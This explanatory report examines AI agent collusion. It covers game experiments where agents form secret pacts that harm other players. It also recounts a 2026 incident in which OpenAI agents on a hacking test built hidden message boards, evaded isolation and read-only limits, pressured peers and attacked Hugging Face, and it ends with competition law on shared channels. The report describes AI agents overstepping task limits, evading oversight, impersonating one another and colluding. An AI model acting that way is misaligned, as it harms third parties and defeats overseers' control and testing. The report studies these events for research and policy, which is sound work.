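| LLaMA-3-70B | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 100 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

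The neutral description still made clear that the channel was private and exclusive, but it didn't call the advantage unfair. Both models that had refused the channel now accepted it, and Claude did so every time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the offer labelled unfair and accepted the neutral one. Someone who wanted agents to collude would have no reason to call the tool unfair, so a model's refusal of the labelled offer is weak evidence of what it would do in practice.

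Acceptance also depended on who seemed to approve of the private channel. The basic offer came from the game's designer, so an agent might have treated it as part of the game rather than as cheating. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed this detail, GPT-4.1's acceptance fell to 52% and Qwen2.5-7B's to zero, but most of the models that had accepted before still did so nearly every time. Removing the instructions to maximise points had less effect. All eight models with publicly available weights accepted or refused as before, GPT-4.1 still always accepted, and DeepSeek-R1 accepted 68% of the time.

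An agent that is willing to collude still needs a partner that agrees. GPT-4.1 accepted every private channel, but only 30% of its attempted alliances formed. When the offer was for hints, it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time, Claude refused every invitation, and only 3% of the alliances formed.

### What private pacts did to the other players

Zeng and Rudzicz then let agents use the tools in two games. In *Liar's Bar*, a player lays one to three cards face down and claims that they match a target card. The next player may challenge the claim, and players who lose challenges run a growing risk of elimination. Four small models, with seven or eight billion parameters each, played sequences of 50 games and could use the tools from game 20 onward.

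When partners had a private channel, their challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, while the share of plays in which they bluffed rose only from 43.9% to 51.4%. They seem to have got away with far more of their bluffs, and their average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80 points per game.

The agents' private messages help to explain why. Zeng and Rudzicz examined 1,869 of them from 31 games. The agents revealed their cards in 79.6% of these messages, discussed which opponent to target in 73.6%, and promised not to challenge each other in 73.7%. These promises matched what the agents later did, unlike many of the Kimi agents' plans.

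The game gives the partners conditions that the sellers and the software team lacked. The channel opens only after both partners accept the alliance, so if they know this rule, each can be sure that the other accepted. If one partner breaks a promise by challenging the other's claim, the other finds out immediately. By the earlier calculations, a small group and fast detection both make collusion easier to sustain.

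In the second game, *Cleanup*, players collect apples that grow only if someone keeps a river clean, and they can freeze one another for a few steps. Once a pair had a secret tool, the other players almost stopped cleaning the river and freezing opponents. These players' scores barely rose after that, while the pair kept earning points. The others may have done so little because the partners could coordinate whom they froze.

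Zeng and Rudzicz measured the harm with an equality score that is 1 when all players earn the same. For example, if two of four players earned 3 points each and the other two earned 1 each, the score would be 0.75.

| Game | No secret tool | Private messages | Secret hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Liar's Bar* | 0.741 | 0.595 | 0.694 |
| *Cleanup* | 0.937 | 0.670 | 0.786 |

In *Liar's Bar*, the hints told partners not to challenge each other, so any pact based on them was the researchers' idea. The agents wrote the private messages themselves, and equality fell further with messages than with hints in both games. Part of the difference in *Cleanup* may be because messages became available at game 5 and hints only at game 10. The researchers repeated each sequence three times. The larger models that had accepted the tools didn't play these games, so they might behave differently.

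### Which part of the channel matters?

The table shows, for each experiment, who could read the messages, whether the agents were encouraged to collude, what changed and who was harmed.

| Experiment | Who could read the messages? | Encouraged to collude? | What changed? | Who was harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Double Auctions* | All sellers, but not buyers | Only by having the channel | Talk and asking prices, with no clear change in trade prices | Probably buyers and sellers, through missed trades |
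| *Emergent price fixing* | Other sellers | No | Agents proposed price floors | Buyers, if sellers complied |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Recipients of each email | Their goal was profit | Agents agreed on prices and some broke the agreement | Simulated customers, when prices rose |
| Nakamura and colleagues, 19 models | The pair | No | Talk, with no reliable gain | Teammates, if the pair gained |
| Zeng and Rudzicz | The pair | Offered a secret advantage | Conduct and scores | The other players |

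The largest change in conduct came from a private channel between two agents, and the weakest effects on trade came from a channel that all five sellers could read. This is not enough to conclude that private channels are more dangerous than shared ones, because the experiments also differed in their models, payoffs, group sizes and instructions, and pairs with a private channel gained little in most of Nakamura and colleagues' runs.

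None of these experiments separately varies whether a message is public, whether it is true, and what each agent believes about the others' beliefs. Two of Nakamura and colleagues' tests come close to varying the first two. In one, a monitoring program read the private messages of agents instructed to collude and reported any plan to the whole team. Across 40 matched pairs of runs with GPT-5.4-mini, the colluding agents' average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. Reporting the plan made it public to its intended victims, which is different from making it common knowledge among the colluders.

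The other test gave every agent a reliable record of when a colleague was available. Agents believed false claims about the colleague in 8 of 40 cases without the record and in none of 40 with it. This shows that agents are harder to deceive when they can check a claim, but not whether colluding agents need to trust one another's promises. Neither test measured how many levels deep the agents' beliefs about each other went. The tests of nested belief described earlier did, but they used questions about stories rather than agents that had something to gain.

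A more informative experiment could send several sellers the same proposal to raise prices and change one condition at a time. In some runs, each seller would receive only the proposal. In others, each would also be told that all the other sellers had received both the proposal and this notice. Software could force the sender to raise its own price as promised in half of the runs and leave it free to undercut the others in the rest. Before choosing a price, each seller would estimate how likely the others were to raise theirs and what they expected it to do. Comparing sellers with equal estimates would then separate the effect of making the proposal public from the effect of confidence that others would raise prices, which the experiment with butchers and bakers could not do.

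## What did the message boards used by OpenAI's agents in 2026 show?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to write to one another, and about 700 of them then attacked another company. Their messages spread discoveries and beliefs very quickly. There is much less evidence that the whole group ever had common knowledge of a plan, and they didn't need it for most of what they did.

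### From a call for help to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent has to use one particular weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string called the flag. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the events from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The transcripts include the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts.

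Many of the tasks were impossible because the weakness the agent had to use gave no access to the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task asked for help in a post that other agents could read.

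| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent posts the request for help |
| Three hours after the request | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| Six hours after the request | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent finds working login credentials for Hugging Face on the internet and posts them |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | The same agent finds a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers |
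| 11 July, about 16:00 | Another agent manages to run its own commands there, and most messages now concern the attack |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop running at once, including the main coordinators |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |

By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for clues about how OpenAI would score their tasks. The attack fits the definition of collusion used here because it harmed a third party and defeated the purpose of the test, although it didn't raise the agents' scores.

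Most agents joined after the discovery on the morning of 11 July. A second agent repeated the method, found that it worked, and posted its own version on the board. Among the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, participation rose from about 20% to over 90%, though some took part only briefly.

Unlike a seller's promise to raise its price, the post described a method that any reader could test for itself. A reader also lost little by trying it alone. An agent that expects to gain 10 if others join in and lose 0.5 if they don't has reason to try the method even if it thinks they are only 5% likely to join. The rapid shift therefore shows that the news reached most of the established agents, but not that they were confident about what the others would do.

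Wijk and colleagues had a model label the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. According to the model's labels, 97 agents wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 were following a direct assignment, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully.

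Assignments also reduced how much the agents had to know about one another. One agent with an unusually large budget sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it. An agent carrying out an assignment needs to understand only its own part, not the whole plan or whether other agents know the plan.

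### Could each agent tell what the others had read?

Any agent that found the board could read it and post on it, but no agent could have kept up with everything. Excluding files, the agents posted between eight and nine messages a minute on average over five days. By the evening of 9 July, the list of top-level entries had reached 14 MB, which, if it was plain text, is more than four times the length of *War and Peace*. An agent therefore couldn't assume that another had seen a message just because it was on the board.

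Agents responded by splitting the board into inboxes. No other agent ever posted in the first one. About five hours later, a second agent set up an inbox, apparently independently, and posted a note asking others to reply there. A few minutes later, it found that an agent with the same task had no inbox, so it went back to the main board to write to that agent. About five hours after that, that agent began using the second agent's inbox and then made its own.

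Other agents copied the practice when they saw it in use. One reasoned that the list of messages in its own mailbox would be much shorter than the main list. By the end of 13 July, about 19,500 entries on the board used mailboxes. The convention spread without a public announcement that reached everyone, because each new mailbox also served as an example.

Mailboxes made messages easier to find but less public. Any agent could open another's mailbox but had little reason to. As with pairwise mail, probably only the sender and the mailbox's owner knew about a message, though a few other agents may have read it too. A sender could more easily guess who had read a message in a mailbox than who had read one on the main board.

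The agent that started the board thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, but most of them had found its messages and copied them. It also didn't know that other agents had opened a smaller board about five hours earlier. These mistakes didn't prevent cooperation, but they show that even an agent that took part from the beginning could misjudge who had learned what from whom.

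The group also kept changing. More agents arrived on 10 and 11 July, and all eleven agents that a model identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by early on 12 July. Some agents lost their recent memories when their environments reset to an earlier state without warning. After one reset, an agent found messages on the board that it didn't remember sending. Its old acknowledgements were still there, so other agents could have counted on it to know things it had forgotten.

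### Were the messages true?

The agents had less reason to lie than rival sellers do, because one agent's success took nothing away from the others. Most of the false messages that Wijk and colleagues describe were mistakes. For example, some agents set up automatic alerts to send information to the board after their runs ended, but several set off their own alerts by accident and posted apologies.

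Agents on the board often corrected mistakes that they could check. One early theory about why their environments were resetting was that they were short of memory. Agents whose environments had reset without any shortage reported this, and the theory lost support. One agent predicted a wave of resets at about 20:20 on 9 July. When the wave didn't come, others quickly pointed this out.

The agents' mistake about scoring lasted much longer. Within hours of the first post, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. But they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. OpenAI explains that the agents had read ExploitGym's paper and public code, which describe such a check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

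No agent could easily discover this, because its run ended when it submitted an answer, so it couldn't tell the others its score. The board's founder also passed the belief to another influential agent. About ten hours after starting the board, the founder gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and told the newcomer that the scorer was strict about how agents got their flags. The newcomer went on to send hundreds of assignments, most of them aimed at getting around a check that didn't exist. The search for clues about the scorer then led to the attack on Hugging Face.

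The agents discussed the strict scorer on the board as an established fact, so each could expect the others to believe in it too. They may have had common belief in it, but they couldn't have had common knowledge of it because the belief was false. Their agreement added little evidence for the belief, because they had relied on the same paper and code.

Agents also couldn't be sure who had written a message, because anyone could post under any name. Around 07:00 on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had mixed up two names, posted as another agent and triggered an action by mistake. About half an hour later, a coordinator published a public key and announced that future go-ahead messages would need a signature. At least 19 agents posted keys within two and a half hours, and together they signed 429 messages by the end of the day.

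The signing scheme made impersonation harder but didn't prove who each agent was. Agents posted their keys on the same open board as everything else, so an impostor could have claimed another agent's name by publishing a key for it first. Signatures also help only if readers check them. One agent verified three signed messages and told the others that the signatures were valid. Another seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature, then posted that it had followed a signed authorisation. An agent that read this post could easily have assumed that someone had verified the signature.

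### Did the agents understand one another?

The founder's first post, only a few words long, asked for ideas about a bug with "no consumer", meaning that no other part of the program used the bug's output. Wijk and colleagues thought such a message would be hard to understand without more context, but agents often seemed to understand such posts immediately. The researchers suggest that the agents shared context because they were instances of the same or similar models with similar tasks.

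Agents still misunderstood each other. In one exchange, an agent asked another to share an attack method that it thought the other had. The second agent replied that its method was for a different problem, but offered to review the first agent's work. Each could then see what the other had meant. Someone who read only the original request would have wrongly believed that the second agent had the requested method.

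Training may also have taught the agents to look for one another. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an earlier message board that began in May, when an agent left a note asking for a missing file. OpenAI took the service that hosted it offline on 5 July. The agents that built the July board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed, which could have given them a shared tendency to leave notes and answer them. But agents that found the July board were often surprised and excited, so they probably didn't start out knowing that others would be there.

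### When does silence mean consent?

The agents developed rules for work that could interfere with another agent's. They used HOLD to ask others to wait, GO to tell them to proceed, and VETO to block a proposal. An agent could also announce what it was about to do and treat silence as permission.

In one case, a team had agreed that only agent B would write to a particular shared file. The file disappeared, and B didn't respond. Agent D had a copy but was reluctant to break the rule. It recalled that another teammate had waited before acting in a similar emergency, so it announced its own countdown. Nobody vetoed the plan, and D restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D and said it would not write to the file itself.

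In another case, an agent posted a proposal with higher stakes and gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto it. None did, so the agent went ahead. Their silence was almost no evidence that they agreed, because they had hardly any chance to read the proposal and respond.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody would object to its plan. If an objector would be 90% likely to see the announcement and reply in time, silence lowers that chance to 4%. If an objector would be only 2% likely to reply within 40 seconds, silence lowers it only to 29.6%. Treating silence as consent therefore works only if the agents have good reason to believe others are reading.

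Silence was more informative when the agents expected a report. One agent announced a risky experiment on its own environment and promised to post the result, but never did. Within about ten minutes, the other agents concluded that the experiment had permanently disabled it and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. The agent's transcript does end right after the experiment.

Some agents went further and took the absence of any HOLD as permission. One found credentials for a cloud computing service and reasoned that it was free to explore them because nothing on the board prohibited it. No agent had asked on the board about those credentials, so the agent could not infer what the others thought from the lack of an objection.

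Agents obeyed some requests to wait but not others. OpenAI reports that one agent, after breaking into Hugging Face's servers, asked the "swarm" to hold while it prepared to copy data, and the others did. Another agent complained that a peer had ignored several requests to pause and was still blocking its work. A third found that someone had overwritten shared files despite its HOLD request. An agent that doesn't follow a HOLD may have decided to disobey it or may never have read it, and the two problems need different remedies.

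The same rules could prevent harm. One agent with access to an email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and it asked the board for consent or a veto. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means tricking a person into giving access. The first agent now had a clear answer rather than silence to interpret, and it dropped the idea.

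### Appeals to the group

Several projects depended on agents willing to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing. Some agents tried to recruit volunteers that had little budget left. They also approached agents that had already seen their flag and therefore expected the strict scorer to fail them anyway.

One agent agreed to such an experiment, reasoning that it should "obey collective", but later tried to delay it by two hours. A recruiter told it to keep its commitment, arguing that it had nothing left to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others. The agent was reluctant to give up its remaining budget but reasoned that going ahead was the fairer choice. It apparently decided to keep its promise, although Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that it went through with the experiment.

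These agents seem to have kept their promises more often than the models in the experiments on cheap talk. But many believed they had already failed, because of the false story about the scorer, so they had little to lose by keeping a promise. This shared mistaken belief made it easier to persuade agents to sacrifice themselves for the group.

Agents also cited one another's conduct as a reason to take part in the attack. One acknowledged that breaking into outside systems was beyond the intended scope of its task, but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. OpenAI reports that when an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents could manipulate one another, because they didn't consistently distrust goals from their peers.

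At least one agent declined to join the attack after working out that another agent was probably using a Hugging Face account to upload malicious datasets. Another agent continued the attack but refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. Agents therefore did not always take part, even when they knew about the plan and knew that others were following it.

No agent reported the others to a person, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that had briefly considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone. Some agents raised their concerns on the board instead. A leniency scheme, however generous, would have had little effect on agents that didn't know how to confess.

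### A second board on a public wiki

Researchers later found that AI agents had also been writing to one another on an old, mostly unused German-language wiki. The researchers' website, collusion.wiki, documents about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names the agents gave themselves. The researchers consider this a separate case from the group that attacked Hugging Face.

The agents had to answer a series of questions, usually five, by searching the web. In one example, an agent had nearly 16 minutes for the first question, a break of about 43 minutes, and then 65 seconds for a later question. Agents could use the break to prepare, but didn't know what the next question would be. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an agent that had finished could give later ones a large advantage.

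The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet. They found a way around this and began posting useful links on the wiki on 24 May. From 16 June they wrote to one another directly, and over the next seven days they made about 13,000 edits. They shared answers, asked what questions were coming, and exchanged ways around their restrictions. One agent posted such a technique, and fourteen minutes later another reported that it had worked.

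Each agent had apparently been told a different, randomly chosen date, and many put the date in their names, as in "OAIResearchMar26". An agent told it is March can't arrange to act "at noon tomorrow" with one told it is May, unless both use the wiki's clock. Timestamped common knowledge would therefore have been hard to reach. The agents could still share answers, because an answer is just as useful to an agent with the wrong date.

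Readers also left little trace that other agents could see. In June, the wiki received 380,901 requests from internet addresses that OpenAI lists for its web-fetching tool, so the agents probably read far more than they wrote. The number of agents can't be determined from the number of posts and names, since one agent could use several names and many may have read without posting.

The evidence that the agents came from OpenAI is strong but indirect. They used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. OpenAI's fetching tool also usually visited the same pages within minutes. From 21 June, the pages were also visited from addresses registered to OpenAI's offices, and the agents almost entirely stopped posting a day later.

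The researchers could see only what the agents wrote on the wiki, not their chains of thought. They could tell that an agent had posted an answer and that another had thanked it or used the information. They couldn't tell whether an agent expected others to read its post, trusted what it read, or knew it was breaking a rule. They also don't know whether the task was part of training or a test.

### How reliable is the evidence?

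The Hugging Face case is much better documented, but outside researchers had only six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. By the third visit, they had transcripts covering just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. They couldn't run the research model behind the attack, so they couldn't test, for example, whether it would have joined the attack without seeing that its peers had.

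There was far too much text for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The researchers noticed no deliberate lies but say they might have missed some. Their growth figures are fairly reliable because they rest largely on counting messages, but claims about motives and how well the agents coordinated depend much more on the model's judgement.

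OpenAI also influenced what the public could learn. It could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, so many others appear as paraphrases. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also acknowledge having to consider whether criticism would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

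Critics have objected that an investigation isn't independent if the company under investigation sets its scope, can delete passages, and decides whether the investigators may return. They have also objected to using a model that took part in the attack to analyse it. However, OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and gave them much more data each time.

The choice of dates was also disputed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. Wijk and colleagues give the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all their data come from 7 July or later, so they couldn't trace how agents' use of message boards developed in May and June. They also couldn't investigate the days after 13 July, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems.

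### Common knowledge or widespread belief?

No new message on the July board could become common knowledge, in the strict sense, among all 1,200 agents. The agents had no guarantee that everyone would read it, agents kept joining and leaving, and a reset could make an agent forget what it had read. Most of the evidence shows only that many agents learned the same things and expected others to know them too.

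The board's existence probably came closest to common knowledge. Every agent that posted there knew about the board and could see other agents reading and answering one another's posts. Each could therefore be nearly certain that the other active agents knew about the board and were nearly certain of this too. That is common p-belief with a high p, at least among agents that posted regularly. The same may be true of the expectation that agents there would help one another.

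Small teams could also build a few levels of knowledge about particular facts by replying to one another, as B did when it thanked D for restoring the file.

The evidence of common knowledge is weaker for the method of attacking Hugging Face. Over 90% of the established agents joined the attack, so most of them must have known about it, and some wrote that their peers were taking part. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for teamwork, deception and efforts to help peers, but not for what agents believed about one another's beliefs, so deeper levels of mutual knowledge may have gone undetected.

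The agents' successes and failures also fit a group with shared beliefs but no common knowledge. Agents did best with discoveries that each reader could use as soon as it read them. They had more trouble with plans that required everyone to hold back at the same time, because one agent that missed or ignored the HOLD could spoil everyone else's work.

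## When does competition law treat messages on a shared channel as an agreement?

Companies can break competition law without common knowledge of a plan. In the European Union, a company may be liable if it knew about a proposal to limit competition, raised no objection and then behaved as proposed. The leading cases concern messages that people read or computer systems that people watched, so it is less clear how the law applies when one AI agent writes a message and another reads it.

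### Why messages matter so much

Two petrol stations may both charge a high price because each watches the other's sign and decides for itself what to charge. This parallel conduct is generally lawful, even if drivers would pay less if the stations competed harder. Much of what economists call tacit collusion is therefore legal.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements and also "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without reaching a definite agreement. To prove a concerted practice, an authority must show that the companies coordinated through some form of contact, that they then acted on the market, and that the coordination led to those actions.

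The EU's Court of Justice presumes that a company that stays in the market takes account of what it has learned from its competitors. Cases therefore often depend on whether there was contact. Matching prices are weak evidence of contact, because companies can arrive at them independently, but a message that proposes the price is much harder to explain innocently.

### A notice to travel agencies

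The Court of Justice applied these rules to a shared computer system in *Eturas* (case C-74/14) in January 2016. Lithuanian travel agencies sold package tours through an online booking system run by a company called Eturas. In August 2009 the company's director emailed at least one agency, asking it to vote on cutting the online discount from 4% to between 1% and 3%. Two days later, at 12:20, the system's administrator sent a notice through the internal mail. The judgment, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*, quotes the notice in full. The notice referred to the "proposals and wishes expressed by the travel agencies" and announced that from 14:00 the system would cut any larger discount to 3%. Agencies could still give larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps.

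The Lithuanian Competition Council found that Eturas and 30 agencies had broken the law. The fines totalled about 1.5 million euros, according to the Council, and one agency was not fined, under a leniency programme, because it had reported the others. The Council reasoned that any agency that used the system without objecting could assume that the rest would limit their discounts too. Some agencies answered that they had never read the notice, which had to be opened like an email. Others had sold nothing through the system during the period.

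The Court of Justice treated an agency's knowledge of the notice separately from its participation in the plan. Sending the notice didn't prove that an agency knew its contents, because companies are presumed innocent. But if other objective and consistent evidence exists, a national court may presume that the agency knew them from the day the administrator sent the notice. The agency can rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that it didn't receive the notice or didn't look at that part of the system until later.

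An agency that knew of the plan may be presumed to have tacitly agreed to it. It can rebut this second presumption by showing that it publicly distanced itself from the plan, reported it to the authorities, or consistently gave discounts above 3%. An agency that didn't know is not liable merely because the software capped its discounts.

The case then went back to Lithuania, where the judges considered each agency separately. They looked for admissions and for signs such as an agency lowering its discount after it learned of the cap, according to the Supreme Administrative Court of Lithuania's *SACL has rendered a decision in the travel agencies’ case* (2016). They upheld the findings against Eturas and the agencies that knew and didn't object. They lifted the fines on agencies that had objected and on those whose knowledge the authority hadn't proved. In *Eturas*, Lawrance and Linsner (2017)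 point out that it remains unclear what evidence is enough when nobody admits having known.

### Receipt, silence and common knowledge

The notice alone could not have become common knowledge among the agencies, because each had its own mailbox and could not see whether the others had received or opened the notice. An agency could still be liable, because the court asked whether it knew about the notice but not whether it knew that the others knew.

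The agencies hardly needed those higher levels, because the software carried out the plan for them. At 14:00 it would cap agencies' discounts whether or not they had read the notice, so an agency that understood this could expect most of its competitors' discounts to fall. By contrast, an agent that reads "From noon, nobody sells below 50" on the shared board has to rely on nine others to read the post and comply.

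Silence is weak evidence of agreement unless the silent parties have read the proposal. This was true on OpenAI's July board, and the court's approach allows for it. Suppose 15 of the 30 agencies read the notice and 3 of these object. The other 27 say nothing, but only 12 of them know about the cap. Requiring proof that an agency knew about the cap before treating its silence as agreement avoids wrongly implicating the 15 that did not.

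An agency may also read a notice, disagree and keep quiet. The court holds it responsible anyway, because a company that tacitly approves an unlawful plan encourages the others to continue and makes the plan harder to discover. The court's advisers had disagreed about whether a concerted practice requires communication in both directions. According to BECCLE, a competition-law centre in Bergen, the Advocate General in *Eturas*, Maciej Szpunar, thought that companies must reach a consensus, but that in the right circumstances one of them can contribute to that consensus by not responding.

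A company that wants to distance itself from a plan normally has to tell the other participants. In *Eturas* the court accepted that a clear objection to the administrator could be enough, because an agency could not know who else had received the notice. Such an objection may protect the agency that sends it, but the others don't see it and may keep expecting everyone to comply. On a board that all the agents can read, an objector can reach the same readers as the proposer, so a court might expect it to object there.

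### Airline fares as proposals and replies

According to the US government, American airlines in the late 1980s answered one another by filing fares. The Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which the airlines owned, collected fares from almost every domestic airline. At least once each weekday it sent the changes to the airlines and to the reservation systems that travel agents used. An airline could give a fare a "first ticket date", when it would go on sale, and a "last ticket date", when it would end, but neither date was binding.

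The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992) sets out how the airlines allegedly used these dates to agree on an increase.

1. One airline filed higher fares with a first ticket date two weeks away. It kept selling at the old fares, so it lost no customers while it waited.
2. Other airlines accepted by filing the same fares with the same date, or made a counteroffer by filing different ones.
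3. If an important competitor held out, the airlines postponed the date.
4. When all of them had filed the same fares for the same date, the increase took effect on that day.

The airlines had much of what the two generals lacked, since each received the others' filings on a regular schedule, could see who had agreed, and had a set day for acting. A filing was still cheap talk, but if an airline charged a lower fare, its competitors would soon notice and could retaliate.

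The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) gives an example from April 1989. American offered discounts on a few flights between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta responded by offering them on all its flights on that route. American matched Delta's discounts but gave them a last ticket date only a few days away. It also filed equally low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs, with the same last ticket date and footnote code. A Delta employee recognised this as "obvious retaliation". Delta limited its discounts to two flights, and American withdrew the Dallas–Atlanta fares. For many travellers, a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago then cost up to $138 more.

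The government counted more than fifty such agreements. An economist estimated that one of them cost passengers at least $11 million on 29 routes. The airlines settled between 1992 and 1994 without a trial or an admission, so no court tested the government's reading of the filings.

That reading rested partly on who could use the information. Travel agents saw one route at a time and couldn't see the codes that linked fares on different routes. The dates also changed too often for travellers to rely on them. But the airlines had programs that sorted every filing and revealed the patterns.

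The settlement prohibited the airlines from publishing first ticket dates, restricted last ticket dates mostly to advertised offers, and banned codes that served only to link fares. Each airline could still consider its competitors' public fares when setting its own. An airline could therefore match an increase once a competitor had made it, but the first to raise fares would again risk losing passengers.

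### Announcements that customers can read

Publishing a proposal to everyone doesn't necessarily make it lawful. In November 2013 the European Commission opened proceedings against 14 container shipping companies over the "general rate increases" they had been announcing on their websites and in the press since 2009. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the announcements gave the size of the increase, the trade route and the planned date, but not the final price.

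Global Trade's *Container Carriers Commit to European Commission on Price Transparency* summarises the Commission's concern that the announcements could reveal a carrier's intended prices to competitors, while customers learned only part of the price and couldn't count on it. A carrier might therefore change its plans without losing business. Monckton Chambers' *Commission accepts commitments regarding container freight announcements* (2016) describes the Commission's approach as a significant departure from *Woodpulp*, in which the Court of Justice found in 1993 that wood pulp producers did not break the law merely by announcing prices to their customers.

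The carriers promised to stop announcing price increases alone. Future announcements would break the price down into up to five elements, such as the base rate and fuel charges, and would appear no more than 31 days in advance, according to Splash247's *EC and carriers agree to ‘transparency’, general rate increases scrapped*. The carriers could charge less than the announced prices but not more. These commitments bound them for three years from 7 December 2016, and the Commission closed the case without finding an infringement, as Lexgo reports.

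The commitments left some room for signalling, because competitors could still read every announcement and a carrier could still charge less than its maximum if none of them followed. But the carrier had less time to test their reactions, and customers now received a price they could use. A price floor that agents post on a sellers-only board could not even be justified as useful to customers, no matter how few sellers read it.

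### Whose knowledge counts when agents write to agents?

Suppose the ten agents on the board set prices for ten competing companies, and no employee reads what they write. The companies would pay any fine, but under *Eturas* their liability depends on what they knew. If an agent is like a mailbox that nobody opened, its company knew nothing. If it is more like an employee who read the notice and acted on it, the company will usually be liable for the agent's actions, even if its managers were unaware of them.

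The second comparison seems better because an agent, unlike an unopened mailbox, can raise a price. The European Commission took a similar view in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They treat a pricing algorithm as under the company's control, so a company can't escape liability by saying the algorithm chose the price. However, the guidelines don't bind the courts, and *Eturas* didn't involve software that could read and respond to a notice.

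A company might argue instead that its agent resembles an outside contractor, particularly if another firm built and runs it. In *VM Remonts*, also in 2016, the Court of Justice held that a company is liable for a contractor's part in collusion if the contractor worked under its direction or control, or if the company knew of the collusion and meant to contribute to it. The company is also liable if it could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. An operator that tells an agent to maximise profit and lets it email competitors would have trouble arguing that a cartel was unforeseeable, now that Andon Labs has published experiments in which agents formed cartels.

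If courts do attribute to each company what its agent has read, the rules in *Eturas* would probably apply to the post on the board as follows.

| What the agent does | Probable result for its company |
|---|---|
| Reads the post, doesn't reply and raises its price to 50 | Presumed to have taken part |
| Reads the post, doesn't reply and keeps selling at 45 | Can rebut the presumption with its record of low prices |
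| Reads the post, objects on the board and keeps selling at 45 | Not liable |
| Reads the post, objects on the board and raises its price to 50 | Uncertain, because its conduct contradicts its objection |
| Never opens the post and charges 50 because it runs on the same model as the others | Not liable without other evidence of coordination |

The fourth case could be common, because language-model agents often announce one action and take another. A company that programs its agents to object to every price proposal would still need to check the prices they charge.

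Knowledge may be easier to prove with agents than it was in the Lithuanian case, because a complete log shows whether the text of a notice ever entered an agent's context, and often what the agent wrote about it before changing its price. An operator that keeps no logs would have trouble showing that its agent never saw the notice. The operator also can't safely choose not to look, since Lawrance and Linsner warn users of online platforms that turning a blind eye might not protect them.

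American law may be harder to apply because courts there look for a conscious commitment to a common scheme, and it isn't obvious whose commitment that would be when two programs exchange offers. The airline case doesn't help much, because employees designed the filings and understood the replies.

### When competitors share a pricing program

Competitors can also coordinate through a program they all use, without exchanging any messages. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In a January 2025 complaint, the US government alleged that RealPage and six landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive data and to use the software. According to the Department of Justice, the software relied on non-public information from competing landlords and had features designed to limit rent decreases. A landlord could follow its recommendations without learning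 what a particular competitor charged.

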